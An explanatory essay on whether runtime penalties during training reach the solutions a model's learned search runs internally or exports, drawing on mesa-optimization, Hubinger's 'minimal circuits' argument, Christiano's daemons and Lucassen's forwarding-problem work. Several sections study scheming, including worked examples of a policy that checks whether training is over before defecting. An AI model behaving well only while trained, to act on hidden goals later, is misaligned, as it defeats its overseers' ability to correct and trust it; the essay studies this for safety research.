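# Does a runtime penalty on a model reach the solutions its learned search runs internally or writes out for later?

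## Learned search, runtime penalties and the two places a solution can run

A runtime penalty makes a machine-learning model score worse in training the more computation it uses. Developers add such penalties mostly to save time and money, since a model that writes two thousand words of reasoning where fifty would do is slow and expensive to run. Some AI safety researchers also hope that penalizing computation might steer training away from models that only pretend to behave well. Both uses become more complicated when the model has learned to search for solutions. Such a model can find a solution and carry it out itself, or it can write the solution down as a plan or program for something else to run later. How much of the work the penalty covers depends on where the solution runs.

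### Models that search

Programmers specify a score for a neural network's outputs instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A training process then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs score well. The usual process is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score. Outer training is any process that adjusts a network's parameters to improve a score. It selects the model and applies any runtime penalty.

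A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An image classifier turns a photograph into a label in a single forward pass. A language model usually produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per pass, so it writes a paragraph over many passes, each taking the earlier tokens as input.

Learned search is a procedure inside a trained model that generates candidate solutions, evaluates them and picks one. Someone who has to get to the airport searches in a similar way when they consider the motorway, the back roads and the train, estimate how long each would take at that hour, and pick the quickest. Gradient descent, which trains the model, is also a search, through possible settings of the parameters.

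The standard account of learned search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a design that works was done by a person. The paper's example of a network that is an optimizer is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent designed to look ahead through a tree of possible future states before it values an action. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimization, from the Greek for "below", for cases where training produces a network that searches in pursuit of its own objective,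 without anyone having built the search in.

Training on tic-tac-toe has no need to produce a learned search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. In chess and Go, by contrast, the strongest programs of the time searched explicitly. The paper argues that outer training has to spread its effort over every situation the model may meet, whereas a search inside the model can put all of its effort into the situation at hand. A learned search therefore helps more when the task is more varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outer training has 1,000 units of effort for 100 situations that each need a different policy. Spread evenly, that is 10 units per situation. If 300 units instead go into building a search that contributes 15 units in whatever situation the model faces, the remaining 700 provide 7 units per situation, for a total of 22. With only two situations, spreading the effort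 evenly is better, giving 500 units per situation against 365 with the search.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a runtime penalty to have the opposite effect, making outer training work out useful rules in advance and store them in the model, so that the model has less to search for when it runs. They reasoned that a learned search is work that outer training has delegated to the model, but they did not test the hypothesis experimentally. If it held for every task, a strong enough penalty would remove learned search entirely. The question of how the penalty treats the solutions a search finds therefore arises only where search persists despite the penalty, on tasks too varied for stored rules to cover practically.

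### What a runtime penalty counts

In an ordinary network, every forward pass takes the same amount of computation, whether the input is hard or easy. The designers fix that amount when they choose the network's size, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. A runtime penalty can change the model's behaviour only if the model has some control over how long it computes.

An early and clean case is *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. In this design it could update that state several times before moving on, and it learned when to stop. With no constraint, such a network tends to go on for as long as possible, because putting off a prediction puts off the error. The remedy was a "ponder cost", which grows with the number of updates, and which enters the quantity that training minimises:

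total loss = prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

The parameter τ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to save a unit of computation. The network's behaviour was quite sensitive to τ, and there was no obvious way to choose a good value.

For current language models, the natural unit of runtime is the token. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, usually scores only the final answer, so a correct answer reached in 50 tokens gets the same reward as one reached in 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Length penalties change this. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several ways to apply them, including lowering the token limit progressively during training and adapting the penalty to how often the model solves the problem. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, applies the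 penalty to a given problem only once a large enough share of the model's attempts succeed, so long outputs go unpenalized on problems the model has not yet mastered. Training with and without the penalty gave similar reward, but the penalty made the outputs substantially shorter, so at least some of the reasoning it removed had contributed little to the score.

A penalty's charged computation is the steps it counts. The ponder cost counts updates of the network's state, and a length penalty counts tokens, regardless of how much useful computation the forward pass behind each token does. Theorists use more abstract counts, four of which recur.

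Two kinds of runtime penalty count steps. One penalizes the average number of steps a model takes over the inputs it meets, and the other penalizes the number it takes on its worst input. Suppose a model takes 100 steps on each of nine easy inputs and 1,000 steps on a hard one. Its average is 190 and its worst case is 1,000. If it takes 200 unnecessary steps on every easy input, the average rises to 370 but the worst case stays at 1,000. Paul Colognese made this point in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), arguing that an average-case penalty discourages extra computation on inputs that need fewer steps than the maximum, while a worst-case penalty does not.

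The other two treat the model as a circuit, a network of logic gates with no loops. Circuit size is the total number of gates. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the time the circuit takes if all its gates can work in parallel. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in a chain, so if each addition counts as one unit, size and depth are both seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, still takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. A penalty on depth therefore favours adding in pairs, while a penalty on size is the same for both methods. Size also includes every gate on every input, even gates that matter only in rare cases, so a large table of memorised answers can be shallow and quick to consult but still incur a large size penalty.

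Writers on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) often discuss all this as the "speed prior", a term that originally had a more specific meaning. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a probability distribution over possible data that favours data some program can compute quickly, whereas the older theory of prediction favours data that a short program can compute. In Schmidhuber's distribution, the total probability of all data that take longer than time t to compute is at most inversely proportional to t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a closely related version, in which a program l bits long that runs for t steps contributes a weight of 2⁻ˡ/t. Doubling the running time halves this weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

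Evan Hubinger, in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), uses the name more loosely, for a class of preferences that includes all four measures above, some of them mixed with a preference for short programs. One reader replied that counting circuit size as speed is odd, since a wider network of the same depth takes about as long to run. That is a fair point about running time, though the wider network does perform more operations in that time. In the loose sense, which is the useful one here, a speed prior is any preference for programs or models that compute their answers quickly. A runtime penalty is a way to build such a preference into outer training.

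Safety researchers are interested in these preferences largely because of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power or protect its goals later. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a schemer. He suspected that it could not, because a schemer has to work out that it should perform well for now, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just perform well. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds that a schemer must keep checking whether the time has come to act. If training penalizes computation, it might select against models that do this extra reasoning, provided there is enough of it to affect selection.

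### Finding, running and writing out a solution

A search can choose among single actions, such as chess moves, which take no further computation once the model has picked one. It can also choose among procedures, in which case the chosen procedure still has to be run. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), better known for arguing that the fastest search need not find the fastest solution, considers a model that searches over procedures. The model's task is to classify an image using a set of labelled examples that comes with it. The model has not seen the examples before, so it cannot have stored the right classifier in advance. It has to find a classifier that fits them and then run that classifier on the image.

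Three costs describe such a model:

- The search cost, S, is the number of steps the model spends finding a solution. If the search goes through candidates one by one, S is roughly the number of candidates times the cost of generating, trying out and scoring each. Trial runs during the search belong to S.
- The run cost, f, is the number of steps it takes to execute the chosen solution once.
- The writing cost, w, is the number of steps it takes to write the solution out in a form that something else can execute.

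A fourth quantity, N, is the number of times the solution has to run, which the task determines. If the model uses labelled examples to find a classifier, the classifier runs once to classify one image and 500 times to classify a batch of 500.

The model can use what it has found in either of two places. With inside execution, it runs the solution within its own charged computation, and the penalty covers the search and every run:

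charged cost of inside execution = S + N·f

With an exported output, the model writes the solution out as a plan, a program, a tool or another agent, and the solution runs outside the charged computation. The penalty then covers the search and the writing:

charged cost of an exported output = S + w

Suppose the person with a plane to catch works out the best route. If she drives it herself, she spends time on both the planning and the driving. If she sends the directions to a friend, she spends time on planning and typing, and the friend does the driving, which takes just as long. Similarly, the N·f missing from the second formula is work that some machine still does at some time, but it isn't counted in the model's runtime.

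Hubinger and colleagues described a milder version of this in 2019. Requiring a model to finish all its computation by the time it produces its output by itself limits the model's time, but a model that can save intermediate results and return to them later avoids part of that limit. Exporting an output avoids more of it, because the model doesn't have to return at all.

We can put numbers into the formulas by comparing two hypothetical solutions to the same task. Solution A is the sort of method a model would think of early, such as searching a long list from the top each time it needs an entry. Solution B takes more thought to find, perhaps because it depends on noticing some order in the list, but it runs much faster once the model has found it.

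| | Search cost, S | Run cost, f | Writing cost, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1,000 steps | 400 steps | 40 steps |
| Solution B | 1,500 steps | 50 steps | 40 steps |

Each solution's search time is counted from the beginning of the search. A and B do the task equally well, so outer training won't favor either one on score, and they take the same number of tokens to write out. In real cases, a cleverer method might well take more tokens, and a search step, an execution step and an output token might not take the same time. The example keeps these equal so that A and B differ only in how long they take to find and to run.

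## The view that solutions run inside the model are held to the penalty

When a model runs its own solution, each run adds to the model's total runtime, so a slow solution increases the penalty just as a long search does. Among models that do a task equally well, the penalty therefore pushes training toward those whose solutions run quickly, even though it applies only to the total and nobody has written a preference for speed into the model's internal search.

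### Training can change the search itself

Marc Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021) mostly explains Hubinger's argument that the fastest search need not find the fastest solution, but it also considers how that argument might fail. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the parameters that carry out the search even after the search has formed, and if the training loss includes a time penalty, those adjustments will tend to make the search save time too. Carauleanu offers this as a possibility, without testing it, and allows that it may depend on how developers implement the penalty. Carauleanu still concludes that a speed prior is probably not a complete safeguard.

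A search that saves time could also choose solutions that save time if it tests candidates by running them. Suppose a model looks for an image classifier by testing candidates on 20 labelled images, and one candidate takes 400 steps per image. Testing it takes 8,000 steps before the model has used it for anything. A search that drops any candidate still running after 100 steps on the first image would spend only 100 steps on this one. Training under a runtime penalty favours this time limit because it shortens the search, and the limit also keeps slow classifiers from being chosen. This only works if some classifier that runs within the limit is accurate enough.

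### A bound on excess run cost

We can work out how slow a solution could be and still survive the penalty. Let s be the solution that the selected model finds and runs, and let s′ be another solution, equally good at the task, that a different model could have found and run. If outer training selects the model with the lowest total, then the selected model costs no more than the alternative:

S(s) + N·f(s) ≤ S(s′) + N·f(s′)

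Here S is again the search cost, f the cost of one run and N the number of runs. Collecting the run costs on the left and dividing by N gives

f(s) − f(s′) ≤ (S(s′) − S(s)) / N

The left side is the number of extra steps that s takes each time it runs. The right side is the search effort that the model saved by settling for s, divided by the number of runs. Training can therefore keep a slow solution only if the search effort it saves is at least as large as the extra steps it takes over all its runs. If s′ is both faster to run and no harder to find, training will not select s.

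In the earlier example, solution A takes 1,000 steps to find and 400 to run, while solution B takes 1,500 to find and 50 to run. Finding A instead of B saves 500 search steps, so the penalty favors A only if A takes less than 500/N more steps per run than B. A takes 350 more, which is already over the limit when N is 2.

| Runs, N | Total for A | Total for B | Largest excess tolerated per run |
|---|---|---|---|
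| 1 | 1,400 | 1,550 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 250 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 500 | 201,000 | 26,500 | 1 |

If the solution runs once, the penalty favours A, even though A is eight times slower to run than B. If it runs two or more times, the penalty favours B. So the penalty limits how much slower the chosen solution can be than the fastest one, but it doesn't guarantee that the fastest is chosen, and the limit can be loose when the solution runs only once.

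N counts only the runs that share one search. If 500 images come one at a time instead of in a batch, and the model stores nothing between them, it has to search again for each image, so N is always 1. Training then favours A on each image, for a total of 700,000 steps, although B would have taken 26,500 steps for all 500 images in one batch.

So far the number of search steps has been fixed, but Carauleanu's point strengthens the case when training can reduce it. Suppose that training teaches the model to check early on whether a list is in order, which cuts the search for B from 1,500 steps to 1,100. B then takes 1,150 steps in total for a single run, so it beats A even when N is 1. As training makes fast solutions easier to find, the penalty allows slow ones less excess runtime. For one run, the limit here drops from 500 steps to 100.

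There is some theory on how far training can shorten the time to a solution. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, study tasks where a checker can tell whether an answer is right, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. A solver with a checker and unlimited time doesn't need to learn anything, since it can try every possible answer. Training data help by making it faster, and the largest speed-up they can give is

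log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the information that the data D share with the solution h, or roughly the number of bits that knowing the data saves in describing the solution. If the logarithm is to base 2, ten shared bits allow a speed-up of about a thousand. A system that optimizes its time therefore has to learn, whereas one with no charge for time can get by on brute force. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a runtime penalty pushes training to store such knowledge in the model. It is a statement about the best possible solver, though, and gradient descent may fall well short of that.

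One reader of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* extended this reasoning, objecting that if "fastest" means stripping out unnecessary computation, the search should go too, with its result stored in its place. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function. He thought that with enough different functions to handle, it would be hard to beat a method like gradient descent, partly because looking up the answer in an enormous table also takes time. The reader agreed that a table wouldn't be the fastest method over infinitely many inputs, but still expected good rules for solving the problem directly to beat a general search. The bound applies either way, because a stored solution is one that takes very little search.

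### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumes that both solutions do the task equally well. In practice the penalty is only one part of the training loss, so a slower solution can win by being more accurate. With L for the prediction loss and τ again for the price of one step, the bound becomes

f(s) − f(s′) ≤ (S(s′) − S(s)) / N + (L(s′) − L(s)) / (τN)

With two runs, B takes 200 fewer steps than A. At 0.0001 per step, A's penalty is 0.02 higher, so A scores better overall if its loss is lower by more than 0.02. Halving the penalty per step halves the difference in loss that A needs. A developer who keeps the penalty small to protect performance therefore also makes it easier for slow solutions to outscore fast ones.

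The derivation also assumes that outer training finds the model with the lowest total. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* describes a theoretical procedure that would come close. It starts by allowing models very little average computation and raises the allowance slowly until some model performs well, so the first model to succeed probably uses close to the least computation needed. If the increases are too large, though, training may miss the model with the lowest total. With two runs, A takes 1,800 steps and B takes 1,600. If the allowance rises 500 steps at a time, neither fits within 1,500 and both fit within 2,000, so training could select either. Colognese notes that this is a practical difficulty for networks that can run repeatedly on the same problem, because each extra pass adds a whole network's worth of computation.

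Ordinary gradient descent gives even weaker assurance, because it improves one model by small changes and never compares all the alternatives. If it stops within ε steps of the lowest total, the right side of the original bound grows by ε/N. With an ε of 300, training could still end with A at two runs, where A's total is only 200 steps higher than B's. ε may be large if gradient descent can't get from a model that finds A to one that finds B without passing through models that do worse.

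Finally, search and execution must be penalized at the same rate. Under a length penalty, a language model that runs its solution in written reasoning is penalized for each token, but if it runs the solution within forward passes it would make anyway, the run adds no penalty. The bound then covers only the part of the run that appears as tokens.

### How the measure changes the price

The formulas above describe a single kind of input. A penalty on average steps applies the same comparison to averages over all inputs, so the effect of a wasted step depends on how often the model takes it. Suppose a model uses a solution that runs 350 steps too long on one input in a thousand. This adds 0.35 steps to the average. An exact minimizer would switch to a faster solution on that input alone if doing so had no other drawback. But if recognizing the rare input takes even one extra step on every input,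 switching adds more steps to the average than it saves, so the minimizer keeps the slow solution.

A worst-case penalty leaves more room for slow solutions. Suppose one input unavoidably takes 5,000 steps. On an easier input, the model could find A and run it ten times in a total of 5,000 steps without raising the worst case. B would do the same work in 2,000 steps, but the penalty would be the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favor B over A except on the hardest input.

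Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment on Carauleanu's post that circuit size counts all of a model's capacity, whether or not the model uses it. A circuit that searches for a classifier and then runs it needs enough gates to run any classifier the search may select. Suppose the search selects a 50-gate classifier for most sets of labelled examples and a 400-gate classifier for some others. The circuit must contain the 400 gates however rarely it uses them, so it gets smaller only if the search never selects a large classifier.

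Under a circuit-size penalty, f in the bound is the capacity reserved for one run, and S is the number of gates that do the searching. Without loops, a circuit that classifies 500 images needs 500 copies of that capacity. Cutting each copy from 400 gates to 50 would save 175,000 gates, many of which could be used for a more elaborate search. Circuit size therefore penalizes a slow, rarely used solution much more than an average-step penalty does.

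Repeated runs add less to circuit depth than to total steps. Once the circuit has found a classifier, it can run the classifier on all 500 images in parallel, so the longest path includes the search and only one run. If each search and each run is a single chain of steps, the depth is 1,400 for A and 1,550 for B, however many images there are. A penalty on depth would still favour A for the whole batch, while a penalty on total steps would favour B by a wide margin.

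### Levin search and Hutter's algorithm

Long before anyone trained large neural networks, computer scientists were studying searches whose total time includes running the solutions they find. Two classical algorithms show that such a search can have a guarantee about its total time, and how much overhead that guarantee can add.

Leonid Levin published his universal search in 1973. It applies to problems where answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding two numbers with a given product. The algorithm tries all programs at once, giving shorter programs more time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds. The first round has a budget of two steps, and the budget doubles each round. In a round with a budget of t steps, a program l bits long can run for t/2ˡ steps. The search stops as soon as a program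 produces an answer that passes the check.

Suppose the successful program is l bits long and takes t* steps, including the check. If its share of the final round is just enough, that round has a budget of T = 2ˡ·t*. The budgets of all the rounds, 2 + 4 + … + T, add up to less than 2T, so

total time < 2ˡ⁺¹·t*

For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this comes to about two billion steps. The multiplier doesn't depend on the problem instance, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant factor. As Chedid says, the size of that factor limits the method's use in practice.

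Levin search trades length against speed in the same way as the bound on excess run cost. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, so the program has to run about twice as fast to finish in the same round. A program ten bits longer would have to be roughly a thousand times faster. Suppose a second program, 30 bits long, solves the same problem in only 10 steps. The search would need a round of more than ten billion steps to reach its answer, and the 20-bit program will have finished long before, although it is a hundred times slower. Counting the run in the total therefore rules out slow programs only when they aren't short enough to make up for their slowness.

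Past experience can lower the multiplier. Chedid recalls Ray Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to build new programs out of references to solutions the machine has already found. If a reference replaces a long piece of code, the program gets shorter, and every bit saved halves the bound on the total time, so saving eight bits cuts it by a factor of 256. Achille and Soatto start from the same idea, which makes precise the hope that training will make good solutions faster to find.

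Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees and yet can prove theorems, which suggests that they contain an efficient and quite general method of guessing. He considers it an open question whether every algorithm for the hardest class of these search problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs. He also warns that a careless definition of time can produce fake speed-ups, for example by leaving out the final check of the answer. Similarly, a runtime penalty's guarantee covers only the steps that the penalty counts.

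Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) replaces the large multiplier with a fixed cost. Given a program or a formal specification of a problem, the algorithm looks for a faster program that provably does the same thing. It divides its time among three processes:

- One process takes 10% of the time and goes through possible proofs, looking for any that establish both that a program is correct and that it finishes within a certain time.
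- Another takes 10% and computes those time limits for the input at hand, to see which proven program has the lowest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until it finishes.

For any program p with a provable time limit t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c

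where c and d depend on p but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts, which can use up to four times the limit, and from the fact that the running process gets only four fifths of the time. Hutter's example is the multiplication of large tables of numbers. If a much faster method than any now known exists, and its correctness and speed are provable, then on large enough tables the algorithm will take about five times as long as that method, without anyone having discovered it.

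But c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof only 100 bits long, about as much as a dozen typed characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³² steps. The other constant, d, doubles with every bit of the program and of the description of its time limit. Hutter calls the estimates tremendous and uses them to warn against analyses that ignore constants. As *The program is still there* (2026) notes, Hutter's result sets an upper limit on the running time of the best algorithm and does not imply that every algorithm must take that long. A search that uses knowledge of its subject might be far faster, and neither theorem shows whether gradient descent would produce one.

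Hutter's algorithm is much stricter than Levin's about the speed of what it runs, because it picks programs by their proven time limits, but its search takes far more computation. This resembles the choice of B over A in the earlier example, on a vast scale. As in that example, the number of runs matters. Hutter points out that if the same problem comes up repeatedly, the process that reads proofs can continue from where it stopped, so the offset c is added only on the first use. Over N uses, this adds an average of c/N steps to each. With an offset of 10³² steps, it would take 10³² uses to bring that average down to one.

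## The view that the penalty does not carry over even to solutions run inside

A runtime penalty limits how many steps a chosen solution can waste, but a scheming solution may need only a few extra. If a model spends 12,000 steps searching for a solution, five more steps in which that solution checks whether training is over hardly change the total. Some researchers therefore doubt that the penalty would prevent scheming, even though they accept that it counts everything a solution does inside the model.

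### Christiano's question

In *Open question*, Paul Christiano framed his question about the smallest circuit in terms of "daemons", systems with their own goals that solve the problem because doing so currently serves those goals. One of his examples is a circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy.

He had an intuition that a smaller circuit could skip the extra reasoning. He also had a related intuition that a daemon that predicts well must contain some computation that does the predicting, and that this computation alone is a smaller circuit.

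Neither intuition is a proof, and Christiano saw why a proof would be hard to find. The natural approach is to find a recipe for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But the useful part of the daemon may be hard to separate from the rest, and in the extreme case cryptography could scramble them so thoroughly that no efficient recipe could separate them. A smaller circuit could still exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without giving an efficient way to construct it. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost every realistic learning procedure also strongly prefers simplicity. He hoped that answering it would produce ideas for harder problems.

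### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The argument is about policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it looks fine in training but fails harmfully in some situation. This definition covers more than scheming. The argument has four steps.

1. Take a set of tasks and require an average score of at least B across them. Suppose that the smallest circuit meeting this standard first searches for a policy that suits the task and then runs it. Classifying images from a new set of labelled examples might be a task of this kind.
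2. Suppose that for one task in the set, the policy that this circuit finds is deceptive.
3. Build a single combined task, which draws one of the original tasks at random and then continues exactly as that task would. Require an expected score of at least B on it.
4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the separate tasks. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, both figures are 0.8. Exactly the same circuits therefore meet both standards, and the smallest of them is the same circuit as before. Whenever the combined task draws the bad task, this circuit runs a deceptive policy.

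So if the two suppositions hold, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

The circuit runs the policy itself instead of exporting it, so the gate count includes every gate used to run the policy. Penalizing the gates a solution uses is therefore not enough to make it safe. Suppose the deceptive policy needs 20 more gates than an honest one that scores equally well, but a search that finds the honest policy needs 300 more gates than one that finds the deceptive policy. The circuit that runs the deceptive policy is then 280 gates smaller.

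Christiano's shortcut of cutting out the daemon's extra reasoning doesn't work here, because the circuit contains no fixed piece of deceptive reasoning. The deceptive policy appears only after the circuit receives an input and searches. Hubinger notes that, in a sense, the circuit as a whole is working on the right problem. On some input, the easiest policy to find happens to be deceptive.

The proof is short, and the argument depends mostly on its two suppositions. Hubinger's evidence that search can be the fastest method is that people use machine learning for tasks like image classification. His reason for expecting a deceptive policy is based on simplicity. *Musings on the Speed Prior* explains that a fast search will tend to settle on algorithms it can reach quickly, which are probably simple. Hubinger thinks that simple but powerful programs are likely to pursue simple goals, that few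 simple goals match what developers want, and that programs with other goals often have something to gain from doing well in training. Someone who rejects any step in this reasoning can accept the proof and still expect the smallest circuits to be safe. Hubinger also says that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

He argues that the failure arises because outer training prefers small circuits, but nothing makes the circuit's own search prefer small policies. If the search did prefer them, the counterexample might no longer work. A preference is forwarded when it is imposed on a model and the model's own search also imposes it on what it finds. The forwarding problem is to find a preference for which this happens.

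### Where the pressure falls

In 2022 James Lucassen, working with Hubinger as his mentor, spent a summer on the forwarding problem. His breakdown of a searching model's runtime shows why the problem is hard:

r = n(m + f + l) + f*

- r is the model's total runtime.
- n is the number of candidates that the search considers.
- m is the cost of generating one candidate.
- f is the cost of running one candidate to test it.
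- l is the cost of scoring the result, that is, of computing its loss.
- f* is the cost of running the chosen candidate for real.

The first term is the search cost, S. The second is the cost of a single run, written as plain f in the earlier formulas.

Suppose a model considers 1,000 candidates, generating and scoring a candidate take one step each, and every run takes ten steps. The total is 1,000 × 12 + 10, or 12,010 steps. The table shows how much different changes would reduce this total.

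| Change | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the final run alone (f*) | 12,005 | 0.04% |
| Halve the cost of generating candidates (m) | 11,510 | 4% |
| Halve every candidate's runtime (f and f*) | 7,005 | 42% |
| Halve the number of candidates (n) | 6,010 | 50% |

The runtime penalty mainly affects the search. A model saves a lot of runtime by considering fewer candidates, or only candidates from a generally fast class, and almost none by making the chosen solution faster. If the whole class is fast, the chosen solution will tend to be fast too. But the penalty barely favors faster members of that class over slower ones, and a schemer's extra reasoning might make only a small difference to runtime.

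For example, suppose the 900th candidate works but spends five steps checking whether training is over, so each run takes 15 steps instead of ten. The 1,000th candidate works without the check. Stopping at the 900th takes 10,820 steps in total, including the extra steps in its trial and final run, while going on to the 1,000th takes 12,010. The penalty therefore favours the candidate with the check by 1,190 steps.

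This is consistent with the bound on excess runtime, which is loose when the search is long and the solution runs once. In this example, the solution would have to run 1,200 times to take as long as the search. An exact minimizer would still make any reduction in f*'s runtime that made nothing else worse, however small, but gradient descent could easily miss an improvement of 0.04% if a small difference in accuracy favored the slower solution.

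Lucassen also considered raising the share of f* by giving models discounted tools or having them write out their programs. But in most of his theoretical work, he tried to find a preference that would forward by itself.

### Dovetailing and the missing fixed point

Lucassen used dovetailing as a simple model of an inner search. Dovetailing is a way of trying an endless list of programs without getting stuck on one that never finishes. The search lists programs from shortest to longest. In the first round it runs the first program for one step. In each later round it adds the next program on the list and runs every program added so far for one more step. It stops when a program finishes with a correct answer.

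A program in place k on the list that needs t steps will finish at about round k + t. Since the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, a program l bits long is at roughly place 2ˡ. Dovetailing therefore picks the working program with roughly the lowest value of

2ˡ + t

Dovetailing favors both shortness and speed in programs. Levin's search does too, but it multiplies 2ˡ by t, where l is the program's length and t is its running time, instead of adding them as dovetailing does.

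The designer can change how the search weighs program length against runtime by adding more programs in each round. Suppose one working program has 10 bits and takes 5,000 steps, while another has 16 bits and takes 100 steps. If the search adds one program per round, the shorter program finishes at about round 6,000 and the longer one at about round 65,600, so the search picks the shorter, slower program. If it adds 100 programs per round, the shorter program finishes at about round 5,010 and the longer one at about round 755, so the search picks the longer, faster program.

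Lucassen saw this as one sign of a broader link between speed and simplicity. A search that has to be simple will probably run programs side by side, because running them one after another would require knowing in advance which ones never finish. Running them side by side favours fast programs. A search that has to be fast also favours programs it can reach early, which are mostly short. He hoped that a fixed point existed somewhere between pure speed and pure simplicity, meaning a preference under which the best-scoring search applies that same preference to its own candidates.

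An invented example shows how a fixed point can fail to exist. Suppose outer training charges a search for its steps plus λ for each bit of its length, and that only two searches are available:

| | Steps | Length | λ it applies to its own candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search X | 1,000 | 50 bits | 5 |
| Search Y | 600 | 90 bits | 20 |

Training selects the search with the lower score. If outer training sets λ to 5, X scores 1,250 and Y scores 1,050, so training selects Y, which itself uses a λ of 20. If outer training sets λ to 20, X scores 2,000 and Y scores 2,400, so training selects X, which uses a λ of 5. Y wins whenever the outer λ is below 10, and X wins whenever it is above 10. They tie at 10, but neither uses 10, so training never selects a search that uses the same λ as outer training.

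Lucassen found such jumps even when he allowed only dovetailing searches that differ in the ratio of programs added to steps run. Storing the ratio 1 to 2 takes about one bit, while storing 50 to 99, which is almost the same ratio, takes about 12. Two searches with nearly identical ratios can therefore score quite differently. Their runtimes are also hard to predict, because they depend on where the working programs are on the list. Many theorems that guarantee a fixed point require small changes in the input to produce only small changes in the output, and that condition probably fails here. Lucassen found no way to show that a fixed point exists, though he didn't prove that none does.

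Dovetailing may also be the wrong model. Lucassen thought a strong preference for speed would almost certainly produce a better-informed search. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review that builds on his work, agrees, since switching constantly between programs takes time and memory. It proposes giving up on fixed points and penalizing the final solution directly. Training would penalize the difference between the model's full runtime and the runtime of a version that stops just before the final solution starts. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the difference would be 12,010 minus 12,000, or ten steps, so halving f* would halve the penalty.

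The difficulty is finding where the final solution starts. The review suggests retraining copies of the model with different time limits and finding the limit at which their answers change. This could take several extra training runs every time outer training computes the loss, and it fails if the model dovetails, because the final solution's steps are then interleaved with those of other candidates. The review presents the scheme as a sign that the problem might be solvable in principle, though the scheme takes too much computation to use as it stands.

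The review also gives a reason to distrust any method that seems to work too well, because finding the smallest circuit for a problem is thought to be very hard. It argues, using a theorem that depends on an unproven conjecture, that if training could find such circuits efficiently, private-key cryptography, in which two parties share a secret key, would be impossible. Training might instead find circuits that are only close to the smallest. Safety would then depend on whether the smallest deceptive circuit is larger than the smallest honest one by more than training's margin of error.

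### Circuits shaped like trees

Lucassen did find one preference that seems to carry over. In an ordinary circuit, one gate can send its output to many others, so several parts can share the same gates. Because of this sharing, the smallest circuit for a combined task need not contain the smallest circuit for each part. Lucassen proposes forbidding it by letting each gate send its output to only one place, which gives the circuit the shape of a tree, although the circuit can still copy its original inputs freely.

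Lucassen sketches a proof that the smallest tree that solves several subtasks consists of the smallest possible branches. Each subtask gets its own branch. If one branch were larger than it needed to be, a designer could replace it with a smaller one without disturbing the others, and the whole tree would shrink.

The restriction is severe. If 50 later gates need the result of a 100-gate calculation, an ordinary circuit does the calculation once, with 100 gates, but a tree has to repeat it 50 times, with 5,000 gates. Even a circuit that adds single binary digits normally sends some gate's output to two places.

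Searching takes especially many gates in a tree. To run a classifier that a search has found, the circuit needs the search's result in many places, and a tree has to repeat the search for each one. A search of 12,000 gates whose result goes to 100 places would take 1.2 million gates. So the smallest tree would probably store answers instead of searching, if it could. The rule would keep slow solutions from coming out of an inner search largely by making inner search require too many gates.

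Generalization suffers for a related reason. A circuit can handle new situations by testing many hypotheses about its surroundings against its input and using whichever fits. In a tree, each additional hypothesis takes more gates, and the hypotheses cannot share any computation. The smallest tree would therefore handle little more than the cases training requires. Lucassen thought the proposal probably rules out all generalization, though he left open whether it must.

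### Would stored answers beat a search?

Hubinger's argument needs a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit searches. Rohin Shah doubted that one exists. People use machine learning to classify images because nobody knows how to write the right program directly. If someone did know, the direct program would be faster. Shah suggested that a program for several tasks could use nested if-statements to identify the task and then run a stored policy for it.

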